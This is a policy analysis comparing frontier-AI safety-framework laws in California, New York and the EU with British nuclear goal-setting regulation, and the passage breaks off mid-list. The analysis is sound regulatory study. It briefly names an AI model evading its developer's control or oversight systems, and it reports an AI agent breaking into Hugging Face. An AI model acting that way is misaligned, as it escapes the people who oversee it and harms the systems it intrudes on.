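# Laws requiring AI developers to write and follow their own safety frameworks, assessed as goal-setting regulation

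## Background: the three laws and the meaning of goal-setting regulation

California, New York and the European Union have each adopted rules under which developers of the most capable AI models write their own safety frameworks and then have to follow them. These are California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), and the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. All three deal with severe, large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and not with everyday faults in AI products. The two state laws leave the choice of tests and safeguards almost entirely to the developer. The EU Code covers methods in much more detail, but it also lets the developer define how much risk is acceptable.

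Other dangerous industries have similar, older schemes. The operator of a British nuclear site, for instance, writes its own safety arrangements under its licence, and a regulator can find them inadequate.

The AI rules centre on a framework, which the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks." In practice most frameworks follow an if-then pattern. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen, and describes the tests that would reveal it. If a model reaches that threshold, the developer applies stronger protections against misuse and theft before releasing the model or using it further. Frameworks also have organisational parts. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025),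 which the nonprofit evaluator wrote from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, covers monitoring after release, independent external assessors, the division of responsibility inside the company and the promotion of a healthy risk culture.

### From company policy to legal duty

Companies invented safety frameworks before any legislature required them. Anthropic published the first prominent one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The same month, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. But no AI-specific law penalized a company for rewriting or ignoring its framework.

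In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt to legislate on catastrophic AI risk. He then convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025, and SB 53 was meant to put its recommendations into law. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch", relying on transparency to ensure safety. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

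The legislature openly built on what companies already did. It found in SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, contains nearly the same finding. The complaint on record in both states was mainly about uneven disclosure. Neither finding states that the existing frameworks permitted too much risk, which probably explains a good deal about the form the two statutes took.

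New York arrived at a similar law in two steps. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and on 27 March 2026 she signed an amending bill that repealed the December text and replaced it with one that follows California's law word for word in most places. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027.

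The New York and California laws still differ in some ways. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in its framework, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" each one. New York also sets up a dedicated office inside its Department of Financial Services. Developers pay for the office, which can make rules. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with the office, although the statement covers ownership and contact details, not safety.

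### Who and what the rules cover

Both states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer and has some basic disclosure and incident-reporting duties. Only a large frontier developer must write a framework. A developer is large if its gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York originally used a test based on computing power for this category and adopted the revenue test by amendment. New York also exempts universities doing academic research and covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, while California has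 no express geographical limit.

The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of the American one. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies special duties to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models with high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model's actual capabilities pose no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes. The EU has no revenue test, so a young company with one very large model and few customers would escape the framework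 duty in both states but still fall under the EU's rules.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | EU: AI Act, Article 55, and the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Statute | Statute | Binding regulation, with a voluntary code for showing compliance |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Over 10²⁶ training operations | High-impact capabilities, presumed over 10²⁵ training operations |
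| Who must have a framework | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Signatories with a systemic-risk model |
| Type of risk | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk, same definition | Systemic risk |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |
| Responsible body | Cal OES receives reports; the Attorney General brings cases | Office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General brings cases | AI Office of the European Commission |

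Cal OES, in the table, is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, a body whose ordinary business is disaster response.

The two kinds of risk differ more than their names suggest. Catastrophic risk, in both states, is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also come about in one of three ways:

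- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, and the definition excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form elsewhere. If a criminal personally directs a model through a billion-dollar cyberattack, there is a kind of human oversight, so under the definition's second item the risk of that attack appears to be excluded unless the model has also escaped someone's control.

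The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The impact may come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no casualty figure and does not list the ways the harm must arise. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, treated the episode as a real example of systemic risk. Under the California and New York laws, the risk of such an intrusion is catastrophic only if it could foreseeably contribute to harm on the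 scale of fifty casualties or a billion dollars.

### What binds in the EU, and what is voluntary

The EU's arrangement has two layers, and only the first is law. The first layer, Article 55, requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The article does not mention a framework.

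The framework comes from the second layer, the Code, which independent experts drafted and which was published on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board then confirmed it as an adequate tool for showing compliance (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). A provider that signs the Safety and Security chapter commits to writing a framework, carrying it out and keeping it up to date. Article 55 allows providers to rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. Following that standard would give a provider a legal presumption of conformity. Article 55 attaches no such presumption to the Code, so a signatory could still be found non-compliant.

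A provider that does not sign the Code must still meet every obligation in Article 55. It must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that the provider compare its own measures with those in the Code (a gap analysis), and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they adhere to the Code. A signatory may withdraw at any time, but it is then treated as a non-signatory.

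Most of the leading Western developers have signed the Code. The Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Several of the others are small firms, and the safety chapter is relevant only to providers whose models carry systemic risk. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had not signed any part of the Code when Soares reported on it at the end of July 2026.

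For the first year the AI Office could talk to providers about these duties but not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation and require providers to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, though it describes technical dialogue with companies as its "first tool of choice" (European Commission, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By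 late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The EU has also postponed its duties for "high-risk" AI systems, but these are in a different part of the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

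### Three ways to regulate a roof

Suppose a government wants fewer builders to fall off roofs. It could order contractors to put a guard rail at least 950 millimetres high along every open edge. This is prescriptive regulation, in which the rule specifies what to do. An inspector needs little more than a tape measure to enforce it. But a rail may be useless on a steep church roof and excessive for a ten-minute repair, and a contractor with a better idea cannot use it.

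Alternatively, the government could require the contractor to prevent falls so far as is reasonably practicable, and let the contractor choose the method. One contractor might use scaffolding, another might use safety nets, and a third might assemble the roof on the ground and lift it into place. This is called goal-setting regulation. It makes the inspector's job harder, because the inspector has to judge whether the chosen method is good enough. But the inspector can reject a bad method even when the contractor has followed it perfectly.

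The government could instead require the contractor to write and follow a plan for work at height, covering the hazards, the precautions and the person in charge. This is management-based regulation. Suppose the plan amounts to "workers will be careful near the edge", and the workers are careful. The contractor has complied if the law requires only writing and following a plan. Under a goal-setting duty, the same contractor would be in breach, probably even before anyone fell.

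A legislature can combine the last two by requiring a plan that keeps the risk of falls as low as is reasonably practicable. The plan then becomes the contractor's evidence that it has met the goal. British nuclear licensing works roughly like this, since the licensee's arrangements must be adequate as well as written and followed. How demanding a management-based law is therefore depends on whether it contains an adequacy test, a standard by which someone other than the firm can judge the firm's rules.

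Goal-setting as a general approach to safety in Britain goes back to *Safety and Health at Work*, the 1972 report of a committee under Lord Robens, a former chairman of the National Coal Board. The committee counted nine main groups of statutes on workplace safety and nearly 500 sets of subordinate regulations. It concluded that there was too much law, that the detail went out of date, and that so much law encouraged employers and workers to think of safety as a matter for inspectors. The committee wanted a few broad duties in statute, codes of practice beneath them, and much more responsibility for the people who created the risks.

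The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 put most of this into effect. Its central duty is that every employer must ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees so far as is reasonably practicable, which in British law means reducing a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Act also requires most employers to write a safety policy, but the policy does not replace the central duty, so an employer with a good policy and a dangerous factory is still breaking the law. The Act's codes of practice work similarly to the EU's. Breaking an approved code is not an offence in itself, but if an employer that departed from a relevant code is prosecuted, it has to show that it met the legal duty by some other means.

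The term management-based regulation comes from the American scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, whose 2003 article *Management-Based Regulation* sorted rules by the stage at which government intervenes. Management-based regulation applies when a firm plans, technology requirements apply when it acts, and performance standards apply to the results. Coglianese and Lazer argued that management-based regulation suits cases where firms differ too much for one technical rule to fit them all, and where the regulator cannot easily measure the results. Firms know their own operations better than any official does, so it makes sense for them to do the analysis. The danger is that a firm's interests may diverge from the public's, leading it to write a plan that serves itself.

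Frontier AI fits this description fairly well, particularly because its risks are hard to measure. A regulator cannot count the catastrophes that a model nearly caused the way it can count falls from roofs, and several years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence about the next, more capable model. Developers also know far more about their models than any government does. There is therefore a reasonable case for having developers write the plans, and it does not depend on trusting them, provided that someone can send a bad plan back.

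As worded, the three regimes differ on that proviso. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and makes it liable to a penalty if it fails to comply with that framework. The phrase "taking due care" appears in the legislature's findings, not in the developer's duties. The EU Code, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that the framework's purpose is to ensure that systemic risks "are acceptable", and has the signatory define and justify its own criteria for acceptability. Do these laws set a goal that a developer could miss while fully complying with its framework, or do they only require it to have a plan and follow it?

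## How the nuclear duty to make and implement adequate arrangements works

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Great Britain's nuclear safety regulator, judges whether a nuclear operator's safety arrangements are adequate. It does so under the site's licence, which sets out what the arrangements must cover.

The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 requires a licence to install or operate a reactor, or most other kinds of nuclear plant, on a site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) grants the licence to a named company, the licensee, for a defined site, and the company cannot transfer it. The Act requires ONR to attach the conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety, and ONR can vary or revoke them at any time. Licences typically carry the same 36 conditions. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) describes most of them as "non-prescriptive and goal-setting".

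### The standard wording

ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) reproduces the 36 conditions in full. They are short, and 21 of them require the licensee to "make and implement adequate arrangements", or use a close variant of that phrase. The subjects include emergencies, maintenance, radioactive waste and keeping intruders off the site.

Condition 10, on training, shows the usual pattern. Its first paragraph requires adequate arrangements for training everyone whose work may affect safety. The second requires the licensee to submit for approval any parts of the arrangements that ONR specifies. The third forbids the licensee to alter an approved part unless ONR approves the alteration.

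A licensee breaches the first paragraph if it has no training programme, if it has a good written programme but doesn't carry it out, or if it faithfully runs a programme that teaches control-room staff too little. The first two failures would also breach SB 53's duty to "write, implement, comply with" a framework, but the third is a breach only because the nuclear duty requires arrangements to be "adequate".

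The second paragraph lets ONR choose which parts of the arrangements to call in for approval. Unless ONR calls in a part, the licensee can bring it into force and revise it without asking anyone, provided that it stays adequate. Once ONR has approved a part, the licensee needs ONR's approval for any change to it, even an improvement. This gives ONR close control over the parts it cares about most, but it also slows down harmless changes, so ONR has a good reason not to call in everything.

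ONR starts judging adequacy before it grants a licence. When it applies, an applicant must have fully developed its arrangements for eight "building block" conditions, including those on training, safety documentation and management systems. Other arrangements, such as those for commissioning a plant, can come later, as long as they are ready before the work they control begins. ONR may also require a period of "shadow working", in which the applicant runs its organisation as though it already held the licence. ONR then reviews how the arrangements performed, so the applicant has to show that its procedures work in practice.

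### From safety case to operating limit

Two conditions deal with the safety case, which is the documented argument and evidence that an installation or operation is safe. Condition 14 requires adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases at every phase of an installation's life, from design to decommissioning. Condition 23 requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The case must demonstrate that the operation is safe and identify "the conditions and limits necessary in the interests of safety". The licensee must keep its operations within these limits, termed operating rules in the licence, at all times.

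Suppose a licensee stores used fuel in a pond, where the water cools the fuel and shields the workers. In its safety case, the licensee analyses leaks, pump failures and other faults, and concludes that the fuel is safe as long as the water stays above a certain depth. That depth becomes an operating rule. Condition 24 requires written operating instructions to put the rule into practice. These might cover how often to read the gauge and what to do when the level falls.

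If the water drops below the limit one weekend, the licensee has broken Condition 23 even if nobody is hurt. The licensee is also in breach if the water never drops below the limit but the limit was too low because the analysis missed an obvious way for the pond to leak. In that case, its safety case was not adequate.

Some licensees call their limits technical specifications. ONR's guide *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)* tells inspectors to concentrate on how the licensee derived the limits and whether they reflect the assumptions of the safety case. ONR can require a licensee to submit an operating rule for approval, and the licensee then cannot change the rule without ONR's agreement. ONR can also agree to suspend an approved rule temporarily if circumstances make it necessary.

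Another guide for inspectors, ONR's *Safety cases*, sets out what an adequate case contains. The licensee makes claims about safety and supports them with arguments and evidence that someone else can verify. It must look systematically for significant faults and hazards, estimate their likelihood and consequences, and show that its engineering and staff can cope with them. It should also be open about weak points and uncertainties. If it used artificial intelligence to draft or analyse any of the case, it should explain there where and how.

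ONR expects the people directly responsible for safety to own the safety case, and the people who will use it to help prepare it. The guide cites Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Cullen wanted the process of writing a safety case to make people look actively for ways to lower the risk. A case that a consultant writes to satisfy an inspector, and that nobody on the site reads, does little to prompt that search.

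### The six powers

The conditions give ONR six kinds of formal power over a licensee's arrangements and activities. ONR exercises each in writing, and a licensee that fails to comply commits an offence under the 1965 Act, as ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) explains.

| Power | What ONR does | A condition that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Imposes a particular requirement where the condition leaves the choice to ONR | Condition 29: names extra tests and inspections that the licensee must carry out |
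| Approval | Accepts a document, which the licensee then cannot alter without further approval | Condition 23: approves operating rules |
| Consent | Lets the licensee take a step that it may not take otherwise | Condition 30: allows a plant to restart after a periodic shutdown, where ONR has specified that it must ask |
| Direction | Orders the licensee to do something | Condition 19: halts the construction of a plant |
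| Agreement | Allows a departure from a rule that would otherwise apply | Condition 28: extends the interval between maintenance checks |
| Notification | Tells the licensee that a requirement now applies to it | Condition 21: calls for the safety case of a new plant, which may not then operate without consent |

ONR uses some of these powers in pairs. For example, it usually needs a specification to create a hold point, a stage the licensee may not go beyond without ONR's permission, and a consent to lift it. ONR's strongest power is probably the direction under Condition 31, which lets it shut down any plant, operation or process on the site.

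ONR often gets the same control less formally. A licensee can write into its own arrangements that it will not start certain kinds of work until ONR agrees, which gives ONR what it calls "derived powers". These powers have no statutory basis, since the licensee grants them itself, but both sides tend to find them convenient. ONR describes its statutory powers as inflexible and often unnecessary for controlling activities, whereas the licensee can update the derived ones as circumstances change, after consulting ONR. If a licensee went ahead without ONR's agreement, ONR could fall back on its statutory powers, so the derived powers depend on the statutory ones even when ONR doesn't use them.

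### How ONR judges adequacy

The first licence condition defines terms including "experiment", "modification" and "commissioning", but not "adequate", so the meaning of "adequate" has to come from outside the licence.

The safety standard comes mainly from the general law on safety at work. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a consultation draft, explains that ONR judges a safety case by whether it meets the applicable law, including the duty to protect workers and the public so far as is reasonably practicable. Inspectors usually speak of reducing risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Both phrases call for the same tests, but courts apply the wording of the statute.

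A licensee may refuse a safety measure only if its cost, in money, time and trouble, is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose the cost and benefit could both be measured in pounds. An ordinary cost-benefit test would require the measure only if the benefit exceeded the cost. The British standard requires it unless the cost exceeds the benefit multiplied by some number well above 1. No statute fixes that number, and the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) acknowledges that the law does not define "grossly disproportionate". The number rises with the danger. Fingleton explains in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) that, above a certain level of risk, ONR's policy is that the disproportion would have to be very high before a licensee could refuse an improvement.

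Nobody could do this calculation for every valve and cable on a site, so ONR relies heavily on relevant good practice, the standards it recognises as satisfying the law in similar circumstances. Sources of good practice include regulations, approved codes of practice and ONR's own guidance. In effect, a licensee has a strong case that its risks are low enough if it follows good practice, and has to explain why if it does less.

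The most general of these benchmarks are the Safety Assessment Principles, which ONR wrote for its inspectors. One principle in the 2026 draft, defence in depth, is that a plant should have several independent barriers against an accident, so that if one fails the next can make up for it. Another, inherent safety, is that removing a hazard is better than controlling it. Most of the principles use the word "should", and they are not themselves law. The inspector decides which ones matter for a given plant, and expects more rigour where the hazard is greater or the risk less certain. A licensee may take a different approach if it can show that the result is equivalent.

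Two types of guide sit below the principles. Technical assessment guides deal with particular subjects such as safety cases, and technical inspection guides help inspectors check how a licensee carries out its arrangements under each condition.

The principles also include numerical risk levels. In the 2026 draft, each measure of risk has an upper level, called the basic safety level, and a lower one, called the regulatory focus level. For any individual's risk of dying in a radiation accident, the upper level is 1 in 10,000 per year and the lower is 1 in a million. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually, the levels are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million per year for the whole site. Smaller accidents may be more frequent. For an accident that would give someone outside the site a dose of less than a millisievert, well below what the average person in Britain receives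 in a year from all sources, the upper level is once a year. California and New York also use a number of casualties to define catastrophic risk, but they don't specify a frequency.

ONR regards a risk above the upper level as unacceptable. An old plant that exceeds it can keep running only if its licensee shows that nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term, and inspectors should look for a plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible. Below the lower level, inspectors stop pressing for improvements and check only that the risk estimate is believable. Most of the argument is about risks between the two levels, where the licensee has to show that it has done everything reasonably practicable.

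These numbers have no legal status, and a plant is not adequate just because it falls below the upper level. A licensee also cannot rely entirely on arithmetic. If it wants to run a higher risk for a few weeks, for example to repair something, ONR does not accept averaging the risk over the year as sufficient justification. The licensee also has to show what controls will be in place during those weeks and how it would recover if the work went wrong.

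This leaves a great deal to the judgement of inspectors. A licensee cannot look up in advance exactly how much safety is enough, and two competent inspectors might well disagree about borderline cases, which is a real drawback of the approach. The guides and benchmarks narrow the range of disagreement, though critics think their disadvantages outweigh this benefit.

### A plant modification from start to finish

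Condition 22, for example, governs any modification or experiment on existing plant that may affect safety. The licence defines "modification" broadly to include repairs and replacements. It also includes changes to the safety case, even if the plant stays the same.

Suppose a reactor operator wants to replace the ageing analogue controls on its emergency cooling pumps with digital ones. (The case is invented, but the steps follow Condition 22 and ONR's permissioning guide.)

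The operator first has to classify the change by its safety significance, using a procedure it wrote as part of its arrangements. These pumps protect the reactor in an accident, so the change goes into the highest category. A lower category brings less scrutiny, which gives operators a motive to choose one. The guide therefore warns inspectors to look out for changes placed in too low a category, and for large projects split into small pieces that each look harmless.

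Next, the operator writes the justification. Condition 22 requires "adequate documentation to justify the safety of the proposed modification", but does not prescribe its contents. For digital controls, the operator would presumably have to explain what happens if the software freezes, whether one fault could disable every pump at once, and how staff would notice. It would also have to describe the alternatives it considered and show that none was both safer and reasonably practicable.

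The operator reviews the document internally, and for a change like this the review would probably include its nuclear safety committee. ONR generally waits for the final version. It may meet the operator earlier to understand the plan and explain what it expects, but it avoids commenting on drafts because doing so could lead it to assess its own advice and could weaken the operator's internal checks.

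Where appropriate, the operator's arrangements must also divide the work into stages. Here the operator might install the new controls beside the old ones without connecting them, test them with simulated signals, connect one pump, and then connect the rest.

ONR now decides how closely to control the work, based on the hazard, the complexity and novelty of the change, the margins of safety and the operator's record. Operators can usually make changes in the lowest category without ONR intervening. In this case ONR specifies that the operator may not connect the first pump without its consent, which creates a hold point between the second and third stages.

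To lift it, the operator submits its safety case and test results, and ONR typically allows about three months for its decision. Specialist inspectors assess the parts that matter most, and the lead inspector may visit the site to see whether the staff are ready. A written report records the reasons for the decision. If the decision is unusually contentious, ONR can ask other senior inspectors for their views. They reply in writing and do not confer until everyone has answered, to avoid groupthink.

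ONR consents, and the operator connects the first pump. A week later the new controls start resetting themselves for no clear reason. A competent operator would stop work under its own procedures. If it carries on, ONR can direct it to halt, and it may not resume without ONR's consent. Condition 22 lets ONR do this without first proving that the operator broke one of its own rules, so ONR can act even if the operator followed its plan perfectly and the plan itself is at fault.

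Once the fault has been found and the remaining pumps connected, the operator updates its safety case and operating instructions. If the new controls require changing an operating rule that ONR approved, the operator needs a further approval before making the change.

ONR sometimes sets hold points long before any radiation is present, for instance before a builder pours the first concrete for a reactor building. The timing matters because the legal standard takes account of cost, and moving a wall costs very little on a drawing but a great deal once the wall is built. A licensee that builds first could argue, perhaps correctly, that the safer layout is no longer reasonably practicable. An early hold point lets ONR question the layout while it is still cheap to change.

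### What the conditions still prescribe

A few conditions leave the licensee no choice of method. Condition 13 requires a nuclear safety committee with at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the licensee's operation. At least five must attend each meeting, including an independent member, and the licensee must send ONR a full record within 14 days. Condition 6 requires the licensee to keep its documents for 30 years unless ONR approves another period. Separate regulations limit the annual radiation dose to 20 millisieverts for workers and 1 millisievert for the public.

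The detailed rules in the licence mostly concern records and independent advice, where sites have little reason to differ. A minimum committee size, for example, is easy to check and unlikely to be dangerous at any site, whereas a single compulsory design for cooling pumps could be dangerous at some.

### Cost, caution and reform

The approach has serious critics. A Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton, which the Prime Minister announced in February 2025, published its report that November. It found that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and called regulation central to the industry's relative decline. The report covered planning and environmental law as well as safety, and blamed indecisive government departments and an industry with weak incentives to control costs. It described the sector's safety record as excellent.

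One of its main complaints was that the reasonable-practicability standard had come to work as a ratchet. When a regulator suggests an improvement, the licensee agrees instead of arguing that the cost is excessive, because it fears delay or damage to its reputation and much of the industry faces little competition. The improvement then becomes part of good practice, and the next licensee has to match it. In principle, the cost side of the test should stop this, but it works only if licensees are willing to use it.

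Fingleton's clearest example is a number. In the edition of the principles that the taskforce examined, the lower benchmark for a member of the public was a dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year from a site's normal operation. ONR derived it from two assumptions: that a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and that each sievert of radiation adds 5% to a person's risk of fatal cancer, however small the dose. Dividing one by the other gives

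$$\frac{0.000001}{0.05} = 0.00002 \text{ sieverts} = 0.02 \text{ millisieverts}.$$

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures. A single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08, which is four times the benchmark.

The comparison does not show that the legal standard is wrong. If a licensee can cut a tiny dose at almost no cost, it should probably do so, however much radiation people receive from the ground. If the cut would cost tens of millions of pounds, the standard already does not require it. The benchmark was also never a legal limit. Fingleton's objection is strongest as the point that people treat the lowest number on the page as a target, whatever its official status.

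Relevant good practice can likewise turn into a set of rules if firms are too cautious to propose the alternatives that the guidance allows. One licensee told the taskforce that it had passed up modular manufacturing methods, which could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would not like them, but the regulator said that nobody had asked.

Fingleton similarly found that safety cases had grown too long and complex, and recommended returning them to their original purpose as working documents for the people who run the plant. ONR already asks for much the same thing in its guidance, which suggests that guidance alone is not enough to achieve this.

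Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the cost comes from ONR's caution in judging adequacy and how much from planning delays, skills shortages or poor management, because the report does not directly reference the consultation responses or the evidence behind its case studies. This was partly so that people could speak openly.

The replies were mostly friendly. ONR's chief executive, Mike Finnerty, wrote in the foreword to the 2026 licensing guide that the taskforce had identified areas where ONR could become more efficient, but he described ONR's existing process as proportionate and flexible. The industry's trade association, the NIA, called British standards "world renowned" but said the processes had developed piecemeal. Adelard's *Nuclear regulations in transition*, a response to the taskforce's earlier interim report, argued that a more realistic short-term gain would come from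 building a series of stations to one design and licensing that design only once.

The legal test itself is more sharply disputed. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* argues that the test should be whether a measure is proportionate, rather than whether it is grossly disproportionate. The law firm has a stake in the change, since it proposed a test of this kind and says that the taskforce adopted it almost unchanged. The change would bring k, as used above, much closer to 1. The present test deliberately favours safety when the costs and benefits are close or uncertain, and a neutral test would give up some of that protection to lower costs.

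The UK government accepted all the taskforce's recommendations in principle in November 2025. It also published nine principles for applying the ALARP standard, according to Burges Salmon's *Unlocking the future*. In its full response in March 2026, it was more cautious about the legal test. It promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and to consult on how to do so without reducing protection. It also planned an expert panel on tolerable risk, shorter safety cases, and a Nuclear Commission to settle disputes between regulators. ONR would gain the power to take account of national security, climate and economic growth in its decisions. The government aimed to complete the programme by the end of 2027, if parliamentary time allowed.

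ONR's draft principles already reflect some of this. Earlier editions called the lower benchmark a "basic safety objective", and the 2026 draft renames it the regulatory focus level. ONR now tells inspectors that these levels "should not be viewed as targets or objectives", apparently in direct response to Fingleton. The government expected the final guidance in December 2026. ONR's April 2026 licensing guide still lists the same 36 conditions, and the reforms mainly concern how much safety ONR should demand before it accepts a licensee's arrangements as adequate.

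## What the laws require a framework to contain

A British nuclear licence requires adequate arrangements for each subject it covers. SB 53 also has a list of subjects, but the developer's duty is to publish a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" each one. The California Legislature listed ten of them in section 22757.12(a):

- Four deal with the danger itself. They are setting capability thresholds and testing whether a model has reached them, applying mitigations when it has, reviewing the tests and the "adequacy of mitigations" before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and managing the risks of internal use, such as a model that gets around the systems meant to oversee it.
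- Two deal with protection and response: cybersecurity for unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and the handling of critical safety incidents.
- Two deal with outsiders: drawing on national standards, international standards and industry best practice, and using third parties to assess risks and mitigations.
- Two deal with upkeep: revising the framework, and internal governance to make sure that staff carry it out.

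The word "adequacy" does appear in the list, but the developer does the reviewing.

A developer can describe an approach that demands little of it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company designates as its framework under SB 53, states that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". That sentence describes OpenAI's approach to third-party assessment, but OpenAI could probably comply with it in a year when it consulted nobody.

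The list still constrains developers somewhat, because a framework must cover all ten subjects and several of them presuppose that the developer does something. A developer with no capability thresholds would struggle to describe how it defines the "thresholds used" to spot dangerous models, and the Attorney General could argue that its framework is incomplete. The developer could reply that its approach is to rely on expert judgement. A court could plausibly accept either argument.

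SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer may redact the published text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

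Because developers must also follow the frameworks they write, these rules encourage cautious drafting. A developer that promises four weeks of biological testing and stops after three has broken the law, while a competitor that promises "appropriate testing" and tests for three days has a much better defence.

### New York's wording

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same ten subjects but requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. "Handles" is probably a little closer to actual practice than California's "approaches", since a company can have an approach to a problem it has not yet dealt with. "In detail" seems more important, because New York's Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish "a compliant document". A framework with one vague sentence on each subject would therefore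 be risky in New York even if it passed in California.

New York's new office could perhaps use its rulemaking power to define how much detail is enough. But the examples in the rulemaking section are about extra reporting and publication, such as having developers send their frameworks to the office.

New York's original text was more specific. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that a developer's "safety and security protocol" had to specify protections that would reduce the risk of critical harm, detail its testing procedures, describe its cybersecurity and designate senior staff responsible for compliance. The amendment replaced this with California's list. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, similarly found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while more modest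 ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

### The EU Code, from framework to model report

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is 40 pages long, with ten commitments and four appendices. Only the first commitment concerns the framework, and the framework itself can be fairly brief. It needs "a high-level description" of the signatory's processes for assessing and reducing systemic risk, together with some specific items:

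- the points during development at which the signatory will run quick extra tests;
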